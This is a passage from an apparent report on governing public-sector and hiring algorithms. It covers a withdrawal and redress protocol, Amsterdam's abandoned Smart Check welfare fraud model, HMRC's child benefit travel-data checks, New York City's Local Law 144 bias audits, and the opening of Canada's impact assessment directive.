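|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | General distrust of the organisation | Do people distrust it even if the system never affected them? |
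| Accountability | Repairs that nobody is responsible for | Can the organisation name the person in charge of putting things right? |
| Capability | Staff who have lost the skills to decide | Could they do the job competently without the system? |
| Data | The system's scores and labels in the records | Do current records still contain them? |
| Procedural | Routines built around the system | Do staff still work as if its outputs existed? |
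| Equity | Harm that nobody has repaired | Are particular people still suffering from its past decisions? |

The last type is residual harm to people. The other five are kinds of damage to the organisation that can lead to more such harm. A fraud score left on a claimant's file may persuade an official to investigate her again years after the agency deleted the model that produced it. Lost skills make the fallback worse when the organisation needs it. The categories overlap, and Frimpong allows an auditor to put one problem under several of them.

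The evidence is uneven. The Dutch scandal, which brought down the government in January 2021, is a well-documented example of distrust, unclear responsibility and lasting harm to families. For routines and skills, Frimpong relies on a hiring tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. The tool learned from ten years of mostly male recruits and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned it after failing to correct the bias reliably, but nobody outside the company has shown whether the tool changed how its recruiters judged applicants afterwards. Frimpong acknowledges that any such effect is an inference. The teachers' grades in Bangladesh are better evidence that an algorithm's requirements can survive in the data, though they come from a small set of interviews.

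### What a complete withdrawal would include

Frimpong proposes a protocol for withdrawing a system. In one of its first steps, the organisation would archive the system's outputs, its decision logs and a snapshot of the data before anyone deletes anything, because without these records nobody can work out whom the system harmed. A regulator that orders a company to destroy a model should therefore make sure that the company first saves a record of the model's decisions, even if it must give up the model and its training data.

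The organisation should then tell people what happened. Frimpong's protocol gives them a way to challenge past decisions, but that is little use to somebody who doesn't know that an algorithm was involved. A direct letter would be better than a public announcement. Other agencies that received the system's scores also need to know, so that they can correct their files. If the system is a commercial product, its other customers need to know too. PredPol still had contracts with dozens of US cities when some of its customers dropped it, and the company changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software.

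Reopening decisions is the most important step, and how well it works depends largely on who has to act. Ofqual first expected schools to appeal against wrong grades, which Taylor later admitted had burdened teachers. It then changed the grades automatically. Idaho's settlement similarly restored people's old budgets. An automatic reversal will be too generous to some people, but it reaches those who lack the time, records or confidence to appeal. It suits cases where an earlier or alternative decision exists and using it puts nobody in danger. It would not suit a child-protection system, where staff would have to review each case.

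Compensation is for losses that a new decision can't reverse. An employer can reassess a rejected applicant, but by then it has filled the job. A family may get its benefits back after it has borrowed money or lost its home.

All of this takes more work the longer a system has run. The agency in the earlier invented example made 7,600 harmful decisions before it switched its algorithm off. To find them, staff might have to re-examine all 152,000 of the algorithm's decisions. At 500 a week, that would take nearly six years. If monitoring had led the agency to stop after 60 weeks, the review would take a little over two. Good records can shorten it further. If the fault affects only people with irregular incomes, for example, staff can re-examine only those people's cases.

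An organisation has strong reasons not to do any of this voluntarily, since it would be gathering evidence for its own victims to use in court. Frimpong therefore expects organisations to adopt such a protocol mainly when a regulator or a large customer requires it. He also suggests some legal protection for those who report their failures honestly, as in aviation. That protection would have to leave victims' claims intact, or it would defeat the purpose of the review. A purchasing contract could also make the supplier share the cost of redress. In Arkansas the state paid the whole settlement, and the organisation that developed the algorithm paid nothing.

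## Testing before deployment: Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

The city of Amsterdam spent about four years building an algorithm to pick out welfare applications for investigation. It tested the algorithm for bias, corrected it, and consulted experts and benefit recipients. In November 2023 it abandoned the project after a trial on nearly 1,600 real applications. The city had very few decisions to reverse, compared with hundreds of thousands each for Robodebt and Ofqual's grading model.

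The city wanted to avoid repeating the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, according to the parliamentary inquiry report "Unprecedented Injustice". Frimpong notes that the authority's algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk, and that families often had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, puts the number at nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the public learned of the tax authority's algorithm.

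### How Smart Check worked

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to the city's investigators. They may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, which can delay the payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check, the city's welfare fraud model, was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more real problems among them. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

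The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can suggest a person's ethnic background. It used an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so staff can see which inputs raised a score.

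A score above 0.56 sent the application to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one employee then checked whether the case deserved investigation. If it did, a colleague investigated, and someone in another department made the final decision. Smart Check therefore could not refuse anyone welfare, but its score could lead to an investigation.

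The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which were poorly suited to the task. The city admitted that whether a case had been "investigation-worthy" was partly a matter of opinion. More than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the most detailed analysis of the model.

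### Counting the people wrongly flagged

A person was wrongly flagged if the model picked out their application and human experts then found no reason to investigate it. Amsterdam judged fairness by comparing this number with the size of the whole group:

**share wrongly flagged = people wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants in the group**

In an invented example, 200 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch people apply. The model flags 60 of the Dutch applicants, 30 of them wrongly, and 40 of the non-Dutch applicants, 20 of them wrongly. It therefore wrongly flags 15% of Dutch applicants and 20% of non-Dutch ones, a gap of five percentage points.

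The model could also be considered fair on the same figures, because half of its flags are wrong in both groups. If the city closed the five-point gap by reducing the number of wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants from 20 to 15, and the model still caught the 20 real cases, only 43% of non-Dutch flags would be wrong, compared with 50% of Dutch ones. When two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, an imperfect model generally can't treat them equally on every measure.

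Lighthouse Reports calculated several of these measures for the first version of Smart Check.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

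The city measured the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It thought the share of flags that were wrong reflected efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. This is a reasonable choice, but it made the first version of the model look fairer than it was to applicants with nothing to investigate. On the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people about 30% more often than Dutch people. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the difference was about 70%.

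### The bias test and the correction

In May 2022, the city ran this first version on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The inputs did not include nationality or gender, so the model must have picked up these patterns from other information.

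The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, who made the opposite errors, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

Amsterdam's data scientists corrected the model by reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Suppose the training data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 40 of the Western applications and 60 of the non-Western ones. A model may learn to associate whatever non-Western applicants have in common with problems. To prevent this, the data scientists could use the following weights:

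| Invented training cases | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, no problem | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

After weighting, half of each group has a problem, so nationality no longer predicts who has a problem in the training data. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

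The correction almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants when tested on past applications, and internal tests showed the model to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not try to correct the bias against men, which remained. Lighthouse Reports also found that the first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting increased the difference. The city missed this because it had not compared applicants with and without children.

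In an earlier study at the City of Amsterdam, a researcher named Goedhart concluded in October 2020 that formulas for making algorithms fairer "don't always deliver on their promises", according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, published by the Dutch statistics office, CBS. She found that how much accuracy was lost by making an algorithm fairer depended mainly on the quality of the original data.

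### Experts approved and recipients objected

The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission all approved the project. The city also completed several impact assessments, including one on human rights. It claimed in its Algorithm Register entry that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than staff did. Both claims were still in the entry when the city last changed it in September 2025, long after the trial had cast doubt on them.

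The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives, first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021, before the bias test. In March 2022 it advised the city to drop the model. It argued that analysing everyone's personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. The city removed year of birth and some other inputs but continued with the project, against the council's main advice. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, presents this as a case in which citizens played a crucial role, though that is true only of the choice of inputs.

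Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also objected. He warned that balancing the data by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment for smaller groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. More fundamentally, he thought the city should not use data on people's past behaviour to judge what they would do next, an objection that no bias test could resolve. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in the month the trial was due to start, after staff had been working on it for years.

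### The live pilot

The pilot ran for several months in the spring and summer of 2023, although published accounts differ on the exact dates. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people overall than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

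The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases were investigation-worthy, which led it to greatly overestimate problems among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the 0.56 cut-off. Nobody has established why the bias reversed.

openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' version is easier to check, because it published its data and code. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier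 results, however. It is also unclear whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center reports that they did, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced their screening. In that case the pilot had no direct human comparison, which is a serious weakness in a test of whether the model was better than people.

The number of applications also limited what the pilot could prove about bias. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 132 of the women and 108 of the men. The share wrongly flagged would be 22% higher for women, as in Amsterdam, but a fair model would produce a gap at least that large by chance about one time in eleven. These group sizes are invented, but chance gaps like this might have made it hard for the city to reach a firm conclusion. The project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not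 "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, decided against this in late November 2023. The city required that Smart Check not discriminate unintentionally, and he could not be certain that it met this condition. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm to the council. The council accepted his decision in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, thought the city could have used the money to hire more people to contact residents personally.

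Amsterdam then returned to its caseworkers, although its own test had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. It knew more about its fallback process than most organisations do about theirs, but it doesn't appear to have used that knowledge to improve the process.

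### Whether the safeguards worked

The safeguards did limit the harm. The bias test kept the first version, which was strongly biased against non-Western applicants, from being used in real decisions. The pilot used the corrected version on fewer than 1,600 applications, and the city still had caseworkers who could do the screening. The pilot also had an end date, so the system would stop unless somebody decided to continue it. According to the Algorithm Register, Smart Check had gone out of use by September, so no more applicants were wrongly flagged during the weeks Groot Wassink took to decide. Robodebt, by contrast, produced more debts with every month of indecision.

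The test on past applications was much less useful for showing that the corrected model was fair. It did not even predict which groups the model would disadvantage. If Amsterdam had launched Smart Check based on that test and the experts' approval, it might have used the model for years while believing it had removed the bias. A test on past data is therefore weak evidence for approving a model, though it can give a good reason to reject one. The first bias test found a strong sign of discrimination without affecting anyone, so Hilde Weerts goes a little too far when she argues that you can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. She is quoted in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, from Eindhoven University of Technology's news site, Cursor.

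A live pilot provides better evidence, but it tests the model on people who have not volunteered and can't easily afford a delayed payment. A larger pilot would have shown more clearly whether Amsterdam's model was biased, but it would also have sent more people to investigators by mistake. The city could have reduced this conflict by running Smart Check on new applications without acting on its flags, while caseworkers screened the applications as before. Experts could then have reviewed the flagged applications and a random sample of the unflagged ones. That would have taken more staff time, and some people would still have faced extra scrutiny, but the model's mistakes would not have triggered investigations.

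Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who worked on the project, said the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a system could make just as many mistakes, but they would usually do less harm, because a wrongly selected person would get an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

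### A successful pilot and a failed expansion in the UK

The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), ran a pilot that appeared successful, then changed the process before expanding it. HMRC pays Child Benefit to 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. After approving a claim, HMRC may have no contact with the family until the child turns 16, so it used airline data held by the Home office, the interior ministry, to find recipients who had moved abroad. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, explains what went wrong.

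In the pilot, between March and December 2024, the Home Office searched a random sample of 200,000 claimants for people who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew the data were unreliable. They included people who had booked a flight but not taken it, and they left out ferries and trains, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry could seem to have stayed abroad. Experienced staff therefore checked the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for evidence that each person was still working in the UK. This removed 527 people, about 12% of the matches. HMRC immediately suspended payments to 3,656 others and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

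HMRC found that 61% of those 3,656 were not entitled to the money, and estimated that the full programme would save £14 for every £1 it cost. It took the 61% as support for suspending payments before asking questions. But the other 1,411 people had their payments suspended although they were eligible. Amsterdam would have treated these people as the main measure of harm. HMRC mostly tracked how much incorrect payment it had prevented, and had no direct measure of how the process affected claimants.

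Three things changed before the first rollout in August 2025:

- HMRC moved the PAYE check to the end of the process, after it had suspended the payment. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available, and it thought the check too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them.
- The travel data now covered the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun.
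- People who had travelled to European Economic Area countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which HMRC had not tested.

At a workshop in May 2025, staff agreed to move the PAYE check and lengthen the letter, without a formal risk assessment. The cross-government board that approved the expansion did not know about these changes and had reviewed results from a process that HMRC no longer intended to use.

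HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week at first and several thousand a week from late September. Around mid-October, a rise in phone calls from claimants made it realise it had to act, and it stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month. The detection delay was therefore about ten weeks and the decision delay about two. Those two weeks were harmful because HMRC was still speeding up. It opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, its highest weekly total, and close to a quarter of all the suspensions came from that date onwards.

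HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in September that about 14,400 had turned out to be eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with around 100 cases still open. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants, which appears to leave out 5,327 people whose payments HMRC restored after a late PAYE check. Some of the 14,400 may also have been ineligible, because HMRC had begun to accept people's word over the telephone.

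Northern Ireland had the highest known error rate. Many people there fly abroad but return through Ireland, and the travel data do not record them crossing the land border. HMRC investigated 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them were eligible.

Dropping the early PAYE check made the problem worse, but it probably wasn't the main cause. When HMRC ran the check later, it cleared 5,327 people. HMRC would probably have suspended payments to the remaining 9,000 or so eligible claimants even under the pilot's rules. The pilot had already shown that suspending payments first would hurt many eligible people, and HMRC expanded that approach to more than six times as many cases.

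Stopping new enquiries did not restore anyone's payments. HMRC had resolved 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so some families waited at least two months. It backdated the payments it restored, but by April 2026 it had paid a total of only £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

HMRC restarted in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. It had restored the early PAYE check, added ferry and rail data and excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland. It also gave people a month to reply before suspending anything. Slightly more than half of the first 650 or so cases it closed still involved eligible people. These people had to send in bank statements and travel records, but those who replied in time kept their payments while HMRC checked.

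## Audits required by law: New York City's rule for hiring algorithms

Amsterdam chose to test its welfare model for bias, but New York City has required similar tests of hiring software since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. The law was the first anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. An employer that screens applicants with such software must have an independent auditor check it every year. If every employer complied and every audit worked, nobody could use a biased tool for much more than a year without finding out. But few employers have published an audit, and the city has found it hard to tell which of the others are breaking the law.

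### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to help screen candidates or decide whom to hire or promote, but the tool must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, interpreted that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. The law therefore does not cover a recruiter who gives a computed score the same weight as an interview, even if the score sometimes changes the decision. Canada's rules for government systems, by contrast, cover software that merely assists an official.

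DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), excludes software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply from the rule, because someone becomes a candidate only by applying for a specific position. If a tool shows a job advertisement mostly to men, the required audit will not reveal it.

An employer that uses a covered tool must make sure an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the latest results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day.

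### Calculating the impact ratio

The auditor has to compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. DCWP (2023) took the categories from a form on which employers already report their workforce to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination. The main measure is the impact ratio:

**impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group**

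In an invented example, a tool screens 1,000 applicants and passes 364 of them to a recruiter.

| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 160 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 108 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.88 |
| Black women | 100 | 26 | 26% | 0.65 |

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, but under a rule of thumb long used in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The ratio here is 0.87 for women and 0.84 for black applicants, so both look acceptable. The problem for black women appears only when the auditor combines sex and race, as the city requires.

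The ratio's main advantage is that anyone with the counts can calculate it without knowing how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

### What the ratio leaves out

For the same reason, the ratio doesn't measure accuracy. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would be useless, but it would score close to 1.00 for every large group. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal commission, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to check this.

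The audit does not have to cover age or disability either. A tool could reject every applicant over 50 and still have perfect ratios for sex and race. The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor is not allowed to guess the race or sex of applicants who did not state it, and the published summary gives only the number of these applicants.

Some tools score applicants instead of passing or rejecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias, because it doesn't measure how scores differ elsewhere in the range. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.00, but if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews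 only them, no woman gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues work for a firm that audits algorithms, but this objection is easy to check with arithmetic.

An audit can also miss a problem because of the data it uses. Several employers that use the same tool may pool their records for one audit, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. A tool that favours women for office jobs and men for warehouse jobs could look balanced overall. An employer using the tool for the first time can rely on other employers' records without contributing any of its own. If there are too few records, the auditor can use test data, and DCWP requires only an explanation of where those data came from.

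An auditor may do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adapts a broader audit method to the New York law. It adds checks on how the organisation governs the tool and assesses its risks, because mathematical measures alone do not prevent discriminatory outcomes. Employers have little commercial reason to pay for this extra work.

### What a poor result requires

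DCWP states that the law requires no specific action on the results of an audit, so a poor result does not oblige an employer to stop using the tool. In the example above, the employer could publish the ratio of 0.65 for black women and continue screening with the same tool.

An employer that complies with the city's audit rule might still be breaking other laws. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes employers as liable for an AI system with a discriminatory impact, unless they can show that the tool is job-related, that the business needs it and that no less discriminatory practice would do. But someone has to bring that case, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces only the duties to audit, publish and notify. It refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

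Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to tell applicants whom the tool has already rejected about the audit's result, or to look at their applications again. A black woman could see from the published ratio that the tool passed relatively few black women, but not whether it had wrongly rejected her. She would have to pursue a claim herself to challenge the rejection.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

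For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool does not "substantially assist" its decisions, a judgement that Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes as essentially left to the company. It may also have posted the audit where the students didn't find it. The students could search an employer's website but could not see how it chose its staff, so they could not tell these cases from violations.

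Some employers may also have chosen to break the law by not publishing their audits. Consumer Reports cites the researchers' argument that publishing an audit showing bias could attract discrimination lawsuits, so a company's lawyers might consider it safer to publish nothing. Employers with good results don't have this worry, so if the researchers are right, the published audits come disproportionately from the fairest tools and are a poor guide to the rest.

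Other counts are similarly low. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a figure of 19 published audits in the law's first six months, taken from *Auditing Work* by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They reported extensive difficulty in finding the 116 they collected, and nobody knows how many there should have been.

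### Auditors' independence and access to data

DCWP's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* disqualifies auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. These tests are sensible, but the organisations with most to lose from a bad result still choose the auditor. A vendor can commission the audit of its own tool and co-ordinate the data collection, and DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Auditors known for being strict might therefore struggle to find customers.

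Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits and concluded that the law "has not effectively established an auditing regime". Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law probably contributes to the data problem because it makes the employer responsible for the audit and doesn't require one from the vendor, which often holds the records and understands the software. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these difficulties are.

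The rules don't resolve such disputes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process. That matters if, for instance, recruiters override the tool more often for some groups than others. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report further problems with the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered. They sell auditing software, so they would benefit from stricter rules.

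### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review found the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. These were not proven violations, and one company may have had several. However, these companies had all published audits, so they were probably not the worst offenders.

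DCWP had a workbook for enforcement staff and an arrangement to get expert advice from the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that the agency used neither when deciding whether companies had violated the law.

DCWP mostly waited for complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public helpline, with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. DLA Piper does not give the number of calls, so the percentage may be based on only a few. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that DCWP received very few complaints and did not check whether its system was picking up the complaints people made.

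Better call routing would help only people who know they have something to complain about. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who received no notice may not know that the employer used one, and even a proper notice doesn't have to name it. So a shortage of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying, although the department had treated it as mildly reassuring. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), DCWP's then head told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". She also said that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when the council passed it.

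DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The demonstrations could make the most difference, because staff who see a tool in use can judge for themselves whether the law covers it.

### Changes during 2026

DCWP became more assertive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance with the city's rules. By November the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making,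 pricing and subscriptions among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Even so, DCWP had apparently not brought a public case under Local Law 144 by mid-November.

New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but it does not change employers' duties under the city's hiring-algorithm law, including the audits.

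Newer state laws have not copied New York's audit requirement either. Illinois has prohibited AI with discriminatory effects in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to notify people that they use AI. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, partly follows New York's but requires only notices. Cunningham and Witt note that Connecticut's courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when someone sues for discrimination. Employers therefore have a different reason to test, because they might want the evidence in court.

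### The charge of audit-washing

The German Marshall Fund uses the term "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for weak audits that make bad systems look respectable. Local Law 144 leaves plenty of room for it. An employer can satisfy the law with a ratio that shows bias, although some early news reports said the law required companies to prove that their hiring software was free of it. Applicants who see that an independent auditor has examined a tool may also assume that the auditor checked whether it works.

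There is little direct evidence that New York employers have used their audits to dismiss complaints, partly because there have been few complaints. The danger is real elsewhere, as when Australian ministers used the Ombudsman's review to defend Robodebt.

Even an independent and severely critical audit can have little effect. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from two outside experts. In their final report in 2020, they described some of the company's decisions about President Donald Trump's posts as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all. The German Marshall Fund points out that nothing could compel the company to go further.

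Defenders of auditing say these faults can be fixed. The German Marshall Fund wants laws to specify who may audit, what they examine, for what purpose and against which standards. It also wants auditors to have secure access to data and safeguards for their independence. It compares algorithm audits with the financial audits that changed how businesses operated in the twentieth century. Its proposals would address several of the complaints about New York City's rule, especially those about access and auditors' qualifications.

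Clear standards are not enough, though. The impact ratio is a clear standard, but auditors who calculate it correctly can still miss most of the ways a tool might be unfair. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, fear that large traditional audit firms will standardise the work until ambitious methods disappear. They studied European and British laws on online platforms, but a low-cost yearly calculation for hiring tools would carry a similar risk.

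Larger penalties might not help much either. At $1,500 a day, a single violation could already cost an employer $547,500 over a year. A company weighing that penalty against a discrimination lawsuit will also consider how likely the city is to catch it, and DCWP's reviews of published audits found one problem in two years.

### Making an audit shorten the detection delay

An audit ends the detection delay once someone able to act receives a result that shows the harm. The employer can stop using its own tool, so even an unpublished audit may end the delay. But if the employer ignores the result, applicants don't benefit from the earlier warning. They are better protected if the regulator also receives the full results.

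The regulator first needs to know which employers should have had an audit. New York could require every large employer to declare whether it uses software to screen applicants and to explain any exemption it claims. A missing declaration would then be a violation that DCWP could identify without inspecting the employer. The audit itself should use recent records from that employer and compare how groups fare at its actual cut-off score. It also needs to test for discrimination on grounds other than sex and race, such as disability.

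A deadline for acting may matter as much as the audit. In the earlier invented example, an agency made 50 harmful decisions a week until it had detected the fault, decided to stop and shut down its algorithm. Suppose an audit before launch missed the fault because it used another organisation's data, and the first audit using the agency's own records found the fault after 52 weeks.

| Invented rule | Weeks of harm | Harmful decisions |
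|---|---|---|
| No audit | 100 + 50 + 2 = 152 | 7,600 |
| Yearly audit, no duty to act | 52 + 50 + 2 = 104 | 5,200 |
| Yearly audit, decision required within 4 weeks | 52 + 4 + 2 = 58 | 2,900 |

The audit prevents 2,400 harmful decisions, and the deadline prevents another 2,300, provided the agency decides to stop using the algorithm. Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no such deadline. A duty to pause would be easier to impose in hiring than in a service like home care, because recruiters can usually read applications themselves for a few weeks, unless the employer has cut too many recruiters.

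## Impact assessment: Canada's rule for automated government decisions

Canadian federal departments must assess an automated decision system before they launch it. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees government administration, introduced this requirement in its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Officials complete a compulsory questionnaire about what their system could do to people, whereas New York City's auditors calculate how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups. The questionnaire score determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

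The Treasury Board has amended the directive three times. The latest amendments, of 24 June 2025, were intended to strengthen testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risks in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

### Completing the questionnaire

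The assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme is normally responsible for its assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guide to the questionnaire, recommends a team that understands the service, its users, the data and the system's design. The department must also consult its lawyers before it buys or develops the system.

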